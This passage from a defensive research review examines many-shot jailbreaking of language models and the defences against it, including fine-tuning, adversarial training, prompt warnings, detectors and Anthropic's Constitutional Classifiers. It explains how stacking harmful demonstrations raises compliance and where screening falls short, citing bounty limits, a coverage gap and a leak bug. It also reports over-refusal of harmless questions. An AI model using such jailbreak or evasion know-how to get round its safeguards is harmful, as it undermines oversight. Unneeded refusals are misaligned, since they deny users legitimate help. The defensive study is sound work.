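Fine-tuning worked on all four sets, two of which came from sources that Ackerman and Panickssery hadn't used in training. Sanitisation worked equally well against harmful requests but poorly against insults. They suspect it did so well against harmful requests partly because the model was too small to follow the invented labels. If so, sanitisation would protect larger models less. Anil and colleagues' test of odd labels on Claude 2.0 also suggests this.

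Fine-tuning also changed the slopes. Ackerman and Panickssery measured the logarithm of the loss on harmful answers, so a negative slope means that these answers become more likely as the attacker adds demonstrations. With sanitisation alone, all four slopes were negative, ranging from −0.022 to −0.003. When fine-tuning was added, three became slightly positive, so extra demonstrations no longer helped the attacker in those cases. The slope for the first set of harmful requests was still negative, at −0.013.

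Training again only delayed the attack on that first set. Ackerman and Panickssery estimated from the slope after fine-tuning alone (−0.011) that jailbreaks would begin at around 256 demonstrations, or 32,000 tokens. They describe this as four times the model's context window, which they give as 8,192 tokens. But *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* reports attacks on the same model with 256 demonstrations, so researchers could check the prediction directly.

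Ackerman and Panickssery attribute their better results to the invented labels in the training data. They report that without these labels, the fine-tuned model didn't generalise beyond its training set. The length of the training attacks may also matter. Theirs contained up to 49 demonstrations for harmful requests and 65 for insults, and no test attack was longer. Anil and colleagues trained on attacks with at most ten demonstrations and tested on attacks with up to 30. The results may therefore conflict less over whether training can flatten the slope than over whether the effect extends to attacks longer than those in training.

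Ackerman and Panickssery also tried two other methods:

- They altered the model's internal activations to mark who was speaking. Small changes had no effect on the attack, and larger ones disrupted ordinary in-context learning too.
- They trained the model to predict the invented assistant's harmful answers as well as the final refusal, in the hope that it would learn to distinguish false labels from real ones. This flattened the slopes remarkably well, but they abandoned it because the model might have been learning to behave badly.

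### What happened to ordinary in-context learning?

To check whether the model had lost abilities during fine-tuning, Ackerman and Panickssery gave it up to 64 examples that turned a string of ones and zeros into a string of the words "odds" and "evens". The prompt contained no instructions, so the model could learn the rule only from the examples. The fine-tuned and original versions did about equally well. Fine-tuning also made the model less likely to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. Its score on a test of multi-turn conversation barely changed, from 7.85 to 7.73.

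Fine-tuning made the model somewhat worse at ordinary conversation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the two models' replies in real users' conversations and rated the original model's better 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's better 22% of the time. The fine-tuned model gave fewer lists and explanations. Ackerman and Panickssery think training on a larger and more varied set of ordinary conversations would fix this.

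These results show that a model can stop imitating harmful answers and still learn a simple rule from examples. But the rule is an easy test, because it looks nothing like an attack and somewhat resembles the number puzzles in the training data. A harder test would use examples that teach a tone or a character, or that contain offensive text for a legitimate reason.

### Preference training and multi-turn attacks

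Methods designed for other attacks also give some protection. MTSA and MUSE train models to stay safe over several turns of conversation, MTSA with reinforcement learning from human feedback and MUSE with DPO. Chen and colleagues tested both against 32 harmful demonstrations, as comparisons for their own defence. The success rates below are for requests from HarmBench.

| | No added training | MTSA | MUSE |
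|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 28.0% | 25.0% |
| Attack success, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| Llama's average score on seven benchmarks | 33.9 | 31.3 | 32.1 |
| Llama's refusals of safe questions (XSTest) | 9.0% | Not reported | 28.0% |
| Training time | – | 5.5 hours | 4.2 hours |

Both methods cut the attack's success rate by more than half, or by between 1.2 and 1.7 in log-odds. Chen and colleagues tested them at only one attack length, so the results don't show whether training lowered the starting point or the evidence from each demonstration. Llama also refused three times as many safe questions after MUSE, so at least part of the protection probably came from refusing more often in general.

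Dai and Patel looked more closely at what preference training changes by comparing versions of OLMo-3.1-32B from several stages of training, all published by the Allen Institute for AI. They compared how each version responded to demonstrations of helpful answers to harmless requests. The table gives the results of the same regression as for the finished models.

| Stage | Coefficient for harmless examples | Effect |
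|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | +0.092 | Increases harmful compliance |
| After DPO | −0.011 | Not significant |
| Finished model, after further reinforcement learning | −0.012 | Not significant |

After supervised fine-tuning, 31 harmless examples would raise the odds of complying with a harmful request by about 37%. The model seems to have generalised from ordinary helpfulness to complying with any request. This effect disappeared after DPO. The last training stage reduced harmful compliance overall but didn't change how harmless examples affected it.

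This shows that training can change what a model learns from a particular kind of example, not just how likely it is to comply at the start. Dai and Patel don't report the coefficient for harmful demonstrations, so the result doesn't show that DPO weakened the evidence from them. The comparison also covers only one family of models. It can't separate the effect of the training method from that of the data, so a developer who copied only the method might not get the same result.

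### Do short attacks in training protect against long ones?

A developer can't train on attacks of every length, so a practical defence has to work on longer attacks than the model has seen. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, studied this for adversarial suffixes, which are strings of tokens that an automated search adds to the end of a harmful request. Adversarial training repeatedly finds inputs that make the model misbehave and trains it to respond safely to them. Fu and colleagues minimise

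$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{utility}},$$

where the first term is small when the model gives safe responses to attacks and the second is small when it answers ordinary requests well. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance.

Their theory uses a much simpler model, a one-layer transformer that reads $N$ clean examples of a linear relationship followed by $M$ corrupted ones and then predicts the answer to a new question. Training uses $M_{\text{train}}$ corrupted examples and testing uses $M_{\text{test}}$. The part of their upper bound on the error that depends on the length of the attack is proportional to

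$$N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4} = N^2\left(\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}\right)^4.$$

The training length therefore only has to grow with the square root of the attack length. If the same relationship held for harmful demonstrations, with a constant of one, training on 61 demonstrations would protect against an attack that used about 3,700.

The theorem doesn't show that training can make a model resist an attacker who can keep adding harmful demonstrations. It assumes that the number of corrupted examples is at most of the same order as the number of clean ones, and such an attacker can exceed any fixed ratio of corrupted to clean examples. The theorem's error bound is also very loose, since it is always at least four times the error of a model that answers zero to every question.

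Experiments on five open models support the square-root rule for suffixes. Fu and colleagues trained the models on suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and tested them with suffixes of 5 to 120. When training and testing used the same search method, the attack's success rate correlated with $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$, with a coefficient above 0.7. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success rate by at least 30% for attacks with suffixes of up to 120 tokens. This training took 12 to 14 hours, compared with about 20 for 50-token suffixes.

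The rule was less reliable for other attacks. With suffixes found by other search methods, the correlation was weak or absent in some models, sometimes because training had already reduced the success rate to nearly zero. Against a jailbreak that repeatedly rewrites the request, training cut the success rate on Vicuna-7B from 84% to around 50%, but training on longer suffixes did not consistently improve the result. Harmful demonstrations differ from suffixes at least as much as that jailbreak does, and even a 120-token suffix is less than half as long as a typical demonstration.

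Later theory extends this approach but does not settle the question for demonstrations. Searching for suffixes is slow, so some developers instead make small changes to embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) proves for a similar simplified transformer that training with larger changes gives a better bound on the error under attack. The paper also adds a penalty that keeps the embedding matrix from stretching some directions much more than others. In tests on six language models and six common jailbreaks, the penalty gave a better balance between safety and usefulness.

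### Learning to ignore the right examples

Fu and colleagues' simplified model shows how robustness can come at the expense of in-context learning. Suppose each question has $d$ independent inputs with a variance of one, and the attacker can move each corrupted example by a distance of up to $\sqrt{d}$. Their solution for the trained model then multiplies what it learns from the examples by

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{d+1}{N+M_{\text{train}}} + \dfrac{d^2 M_{\text{train}}^2}{(N+M_{\text{train}})^2}}.$$

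With ten inputs and 100 clean examples, $s$ is 0.90 without corrupted examples in training, 0.52 with ten, 0.26 with 20 and 0.08 with 50. On a prompt with no attack, a model trained with 20 corrupted examples would on average output about a quarter of the correct value. The simplified model can't distinguish clean examples from corrupted ones, so training reduces the weight it gives to all of them. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) also analyses a trade-off between accuracy and robustness for data drawn from several bell-shaped clusters.

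A real language model can often tell that a request is harmful, so it doesn't have to discount every example. For a harmful final request $x$, the ideal is that no set of demonstrations $D$ changes the answer:

$$P(a \mid D, x) = P(a \mid x).$$

Demonstrations should keep their usual influence on responses to harmless requests. A model that met this condition exactly would be equally safe at every $k$, whatever the value of $m$.

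*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes training with a similar aim. A teacher model refuses a plain harmful request, and a student model learns to give the same response when the request is rewritten as a jailbreak. The experiment used 100 HarmBench requests for training and 100 others for testing. Someone could adapt the method by putting harmful demonstrations before the student's request instead of rewriting it. The published jailbreak test used only rewritten requests, so it doesn't show whether the student would still refuse after hundreds of demonstrations.

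Some released models already use examples selectively, but this doesn't always make them safe. In Dai and Patel's experiments, Gemma-4-31B almost never copied the examples' opening words when it refused, but harmful demonstrations still made it less likely to refuse.

GPT-OSS-20B comes closer to the ideal, since harmful demonstrations had little effect on whether it complied. But Dai and Patel's final requests were all harmful, so their results don't show how well the model learns ordinary tasks from examples. Ackerman and Panickssery tested both resistance to harmful demonstrations and learning from ordinary ones, but only on a small model and with short attacks.

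Selective training also depends on judging correctly which requests are harmful. A company that moderates online comments might give a model 200 correctly labelled abusive messages and ask it to label another. The model should learn from those examples despite the harmful text in them. A model trained to distrust any prompt that looked like an attack would fail at this task. Neither the number-puzzle test nor a standard over-refusal test would necessarily reveal the problem.

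## Can the system around the model limit or screen the demonstrations?

Software around a model can protect it without having to outweigh the attacker's examples. A company can cap the number of examples in a prompt, detect and remove them, or check the model's answer before the user sees it. Checking the answer is the most promising approach against very long attacks, because extra demonstrations can make the model comply more often without making a harmful answer harder to recognise. But the checks miss some harmful answers, and they cover only the kinds of harm their developers trained them to detect.

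### Limiting the length of a prompt

A length cap limits the number of harmful demonstrations, $k$, so a large enough fixed number of safe ones, $m$, can keep the risk low. The last column of the table shows how many safe demonstrations keep the risk below 5% in the simple case used earlier, where $\lambda = 0.01$, each harmful demonstration adds 1 to the log-odds and each safe one subtracts 2. The table assumes 270 tokens per demonstration and 400 tokens per page.

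| Cap on the user's text | Pages of ordinary text | Harmful demonstrations that fit | Safe demonstrations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 tokens | 7.5 | 11 | 5 |
| 30,000 tokens | 75 | 111 | 55 |
| 300,000 tokens | 750 | 1,111 | 555 |

With the shortest cap on input length, the defence would need few safe demonstrations, but users could no longer submit a long contract or a software project. A cap would also limit ordinary in-context learning, because adding examples often keeps helping much until there are a very large number of them, according to other groups' findings cited by Anil and colleagues.

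Even 11 demonstrations may be too many for some models, since Wei and colleagues' attack on GPT-4 succeeded nearly half the time with ten. A cap is most useful for an application such as a shop's help desk, where users write short messages. The developer should still test the model with attacks that fill the allowed length.

### Marking who wrote each turn

The system can label a dialogue as written by the user, so that the model doesn't treat the assistant's lines in it as its own earlier answers. In the two-mode theory, this would lower $\Delta$ and leave $k$ unchanged. A user's story about an obliging assistant is weak evidence of how the real assistant behaves. If the model gave it no weight, the attack would fail at any length.

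Chat websites already label pasted text as the user's, but an API lets callers write the assistant's turns. A service could check which assistant turns its model wrote and label the rest as the caller's. To do this, it would have to store the model's replies or attach some proof of origin to them. It would still have to let developers write sample replies to show the format they want.

Models can work out the speakers' roles without the labels, which is a bigger difficulty. Anil and colleagues found a direction in a model's internal activations that distinguishes the user's label from the assistant's. When they replaced both labels with unrelated words, the activations for the new labels started out the wrong way round but came to match the speakers' actual roles over the conversation. This may explain why changing the labels hardly affected how fast the attack improved with more demonstrations.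 Labels probably protect a model only if training teaches it to rely on them. Ackerman and Panickssery tried this by combining input sanitisation with fine-tuning.

Labels can also help software outside the model. Anil and colleagues point out that a monitor could recognise a standard attack by its repeated dialogue steps and refuse it.

### The warning that cut attack success from 61% to 2%

In a blog post about their paper, Anil and colleagues describe methods that classify and modify a prompt before it reaches the model, one of which cut attack success from 61% to 2%. The paper reports the same figures for a defence that only modifies the prompt, by adding a warning before the user's text and a shorter reminder after it. It mentions no classifier that chose which prompts to change. The blog post compares these methods to Anthropic's handling of election questions, where software identified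 relevant queries and added context. Anthropic may therefore have used a classifier with this method in practice, but not in this test.

The opening warning told Claude 2.0 that the question might be harmless or might be an attempt to trick it into acting against its values, and that it was free to refuse. The closing reminder asked the model to reply only if doing so fitted its principles.

The figures come from attacks with 205 harmful demonstrations. Anil and colleagues' main text gives the result for requests involving deception, but an appendix describes the test set as 256 questions from all their categories of harm. If the 2% covers all 256, about five attacks succeeded.

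The warnings worked far better than safe demonstrations in the same experiment. They lowered the log-odds of success by 4.3, compared with only 0.3 for twenty refusals at the front of the prompt. Position could explain much of the difference, because the reminder came after the attacker's request. The single refusal in SafeEnd also came after the request, and it lowered the log-odds by about as much as the warnings did. The experiment didn't test the two warnings separately, so it doesn't show how much the reminder contributed.

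With the warning in place, the attack's success rate stayed low at every length tested, from 8 to 205 demonstrations. But in the additive theory, an attacker can outweigh a fixed warning by adding more demonstrations, just as with a fixed set of refusals. Anil and colleagues left the warning's effect on ordinary tasks to future work, so we don't know whether it makes the model less useful.

### Removing the examples or refusing the prompt

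Software that detects harmful demonstrations could delete them and pass on only the final request, which would reduce $k$ to zero. To stop a long attack, it would have to find almost every one. If it deleted 99% of 3,700 demonstrations, 37 would remain, which is more than enough for the attack to succeed in the simple case.

Refusing the whole prompt requires much less accuracy. Suppose a detector recognises each demonstration with probability $q$, independently of the others. The chance that it misses all of them is

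$$(1-q)^k.$$

With $q = 0.1$ and 100 demonstrations, that chance is about 1 in 38,000. Under this defence, a longer attack is easier to stop.

A longer attack gives a detector more chances to catch a demonstration, but the benefit is limited because a detector that misses one demonstration will probably miss similar ones. Longer harmless documents also cause more false alarms. If each harmless passage independently had a 0.1% chance of triggering the detector, a document with 1,000 passages would trigger it about 63% of the time. Requiring several detections before refusing would reduce false alarms, but the system would miss more short attacks.

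### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented screening system uses separate models to check the prompt and the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built it to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules for what the system should allow and block. For example, one version allows explanations of school chemistry but blocks help with acquiring restricted chemicals.

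A model without harmlessness training used these rules to write thousands of sample requests and answers. The researchers varied these by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreak styles, and added ordinary harmless text. They then fine-tuned two language models on the results to serve as an input classifier, which reads the whole prompt, including any demonstrations, and an output classifier, which reads only the answer.

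After each token of the answer, the output classifier estimates whether the full answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. If $z_t$ is the classifier's raw score after token $t$, the estimate used in training after token $T$ is

$$(1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_T) + \omega \max_{t \le T} \sigma(z_t).$$

The weight $\omega$ starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training. The first term makes early training stable. The second reflects how the system works in use, where one high score permanently stops the answer, even if later scores are low.

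To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a successful report. About 183 took part actively and spent an estimated 4,720 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all questions in a subject. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. Some participants tried attacks with a few demonstrations, but many-shot jailbreaking was not among the methods that succeeded.

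The prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which was too much for ordinary use. Sharma and colleagues then trained a version that needed less computation to block help with chemical weapons, and tested it on automated attacks. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this version cut the attacks' success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The refusal rate on real conversations rose by only 0.38 percentage points, though the increase was larger for harmless chemistry questions. Running the classifiers required 23.7% more computation.

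### Why an output check is less exposed to the number of demonstrations

An output classifier that reads only the answer can limit the risk for every $k$. Let $c(a)$ be the probability that it lets answer $a$ through. If a blocked answer counts as harmless, the risk of what the user sees is

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{shown}}(p) = \sum_a P(a \mid p)\, c(a)\, R(a).$$

Suppose the classifier lets no harmful answer through with a probability above $\eta$. Then

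$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{shown}}(p) \le \eta\, \mathcal{R}(p) \le \eta.$$

The limit $\eta$ doesn't depend on $\lambda$, $\Delta$ or $k$. Harmful demonstrations can raise $P(a \mid p)$, the chance that the model writes a harmful answer, but they can't change $c(a)$, because the classifier never reads them. With $\eta = 0.05$, the risk stays at or below 5% whether the attacker uses nine demonstrations or 3,700.

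The assumption that $\eta$ applies to every harmful answer the attacker could obtain is difficult to justify, because experiments measure average miss rates. In the test on automated attacks, dividing 4.4% by 86% suggests that about 5% of the attacks that would have worked without the classifiers still got through. That average also includes the effect of the input classifier, and some types of answer could be much harder to detect.

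Sharma and colleagues report that the output classifier mitigates many-shot jailbreaking. To confirm that its protection doesn't weaken as the prompt gets longer, an experimenter would need to keep the same classifier, add demonstrations, and measure how often it misses harmful answers.

### Reading the prompt and the answer together

Some harmful answers look harmless when a classifier checks them without the prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found attacks that exploited this weakness. They replaced the separate prompt and answer classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the prompt. Because this took more compute, they then built two-stage versions that needed less, in which a small classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier.

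In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the internal activations that the guarded model has already computed. It passes on about 5.5% of traffic. The second stage combines the probe's score with that of a separate classifier:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

The combination works better than either part alone, partly because the two tend to make different mistakes.

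People again tried to break each version. A "high-risk vulnerability" in the table is an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

| System | Computing cost of the safeguards, relative to the earlier system | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Refusals in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
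| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with a probe | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final version greatly reduces computing costs. Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The company also describes the final version's refusal rate of 0.05% as 87% lower than the original system's, based on the 0.38% published in 2025. The reduction is about a third when compared with the version of the earlier system in the table.

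The evidence that the final version is harder to break is weaker than it looks in the table. Its rate is based on one vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. If the attempts were independent, a 95% confidence interval would extend to about 0.028 per 1,000, above the rate measured for the earlier system. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final version, but Cunningham and colleagues note that outside experts using automated tools and substantial effort found some for the two-stage system without a probe.

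The simple argument for output checks is also weaker when the check reads the prompt. The probability that an answer gets through then depends on the prompt as well, so it becomes $c(a, p)$. Adding demonstrations could change this probability. That might help the defender, since a long run of harmful answers is a strong sign of an attack. But harmful demonstrations are known to shift the guarded model's activations, which the probe uses. Cunningham and colleagues' main analysis of the probe limited conversations to 20,000 tokens, or about 74 typical demonstrations, so it gives little information about attacks with hundreds.

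Self-assessment relies even more on the model it guards. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude Fable 5 judge each conversation right after responding. At a 1% false-positive rate, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of those labelled high priority. The method takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. However, the demonstrations that influenced the answer are still in the prompt when the model judges the conversation. This is less of a concern because Anthropic uses self-assessment to supplement its other monitoring classifiers.

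### Where screening falls short

People competing for a bounty may find fewer weaknesses than a determined attacker with good software. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its automated system had matched or beaten the best human attack in all 24 comparisons, which covered eight questions and three generations of its biological-weapons classifiers. The system took one to two days, while the bounty programs ran for weeks or months. A bounty program that finds no universal jailbreak is therefore limited evidence that none exists.

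Screening also protects only the traffic it covers. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an 11-month gap in which Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not cover exchanges with contractors. During the test of the 2025 prototype, a software bug weakened screening by letting participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

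Stricter screening inconveniences ordinary users. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a less capable model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The question soon received a normal answer, but the error shows how a low average refusal rate can hide problems in particular subjects.

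### What the defence trilemma rules out

A mathematical result from April 2026 seems at first to rule out complete screening. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, studied wrappers, which rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. Let $g(x)$ measure how harmful the response to prompt $x$ is, and call the prompt safe if $g(x)$ is below a threshold $\tau$. If $F(x)$ is the rewritten prompt, the theorem assumes that:

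- The space of prompts is connected, meaning that it doesn't split into separate pieces, and any two different prompts have neighbourhoods that don't overlap.
- Some prompts are safe and others score above $\tau$.
- Harmfulness is continuous, so small changes to a prompt make only small changes to $g$.
- The wrapper is continuous, so similar prompts have similar rewrites.
- The wrapper preserves utility, leaving every safe prompt exactly as it was.

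Bhatt and colleagues proved that no such wrapper can make every response safe, and checked the proof by computer. For example, if prompts are points on a line from 0 to 1, with $g(x) = x$ and $\tau = 0.5$, the wrapper has to leave 0.49, 0.499 and every other point below 0.5 unchanged. Because it is continuous, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, and 0.5 is not below the threshold.

Refusing outright avoids this problem by breaking continuity. On the same line, a wrapper could leave everything below 0.5 unchanged and send everything else to 0. It would then treat two prompts on either side of the threshold completely differently, as a classifier does when it accepts one and rejects the other. Bhatt and colleagues exclude discontinuous classifiers and systems that reject prompts from their theorem. They also exclude output checks, which act on the answer and leave the prompt alone.

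Adding a warning to every prompt changes the safe ones too, so the strict theorem doesn't cover it, but a weaker version might. If a continuous wrapper changes the harmfulness score of each safe prompt by at most $\epsilon$, some prompt exactly at the threshold will still score at least $\tau - \epsilon$ after rewriting. This limit may not matter much in practice, because a company can set $\tau$ low enough that responses at the threshold are mild. A stronger theorem shows that some prompts remain above the threshold, but only if harmfulness rises steeply enough compared with how much the wrapper can reduce it.

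Real prompts are sequences of separate tokens and don't form a continuous space. For a finite set of prompts, Bhatt and colleagues proved that a wrapper which preserves safe prompts and makes every response safe must turn at least two prompts into the same one. A system that replaces every attack with the same harmless prompt merges prompts in this way by design. Identifying the attacks is harder. The wrapper that sends everything from 0.5 upwards to 0 works because it uses each prompt's exact score, but a real classifier has to estimate the score and is sometimes wrong.
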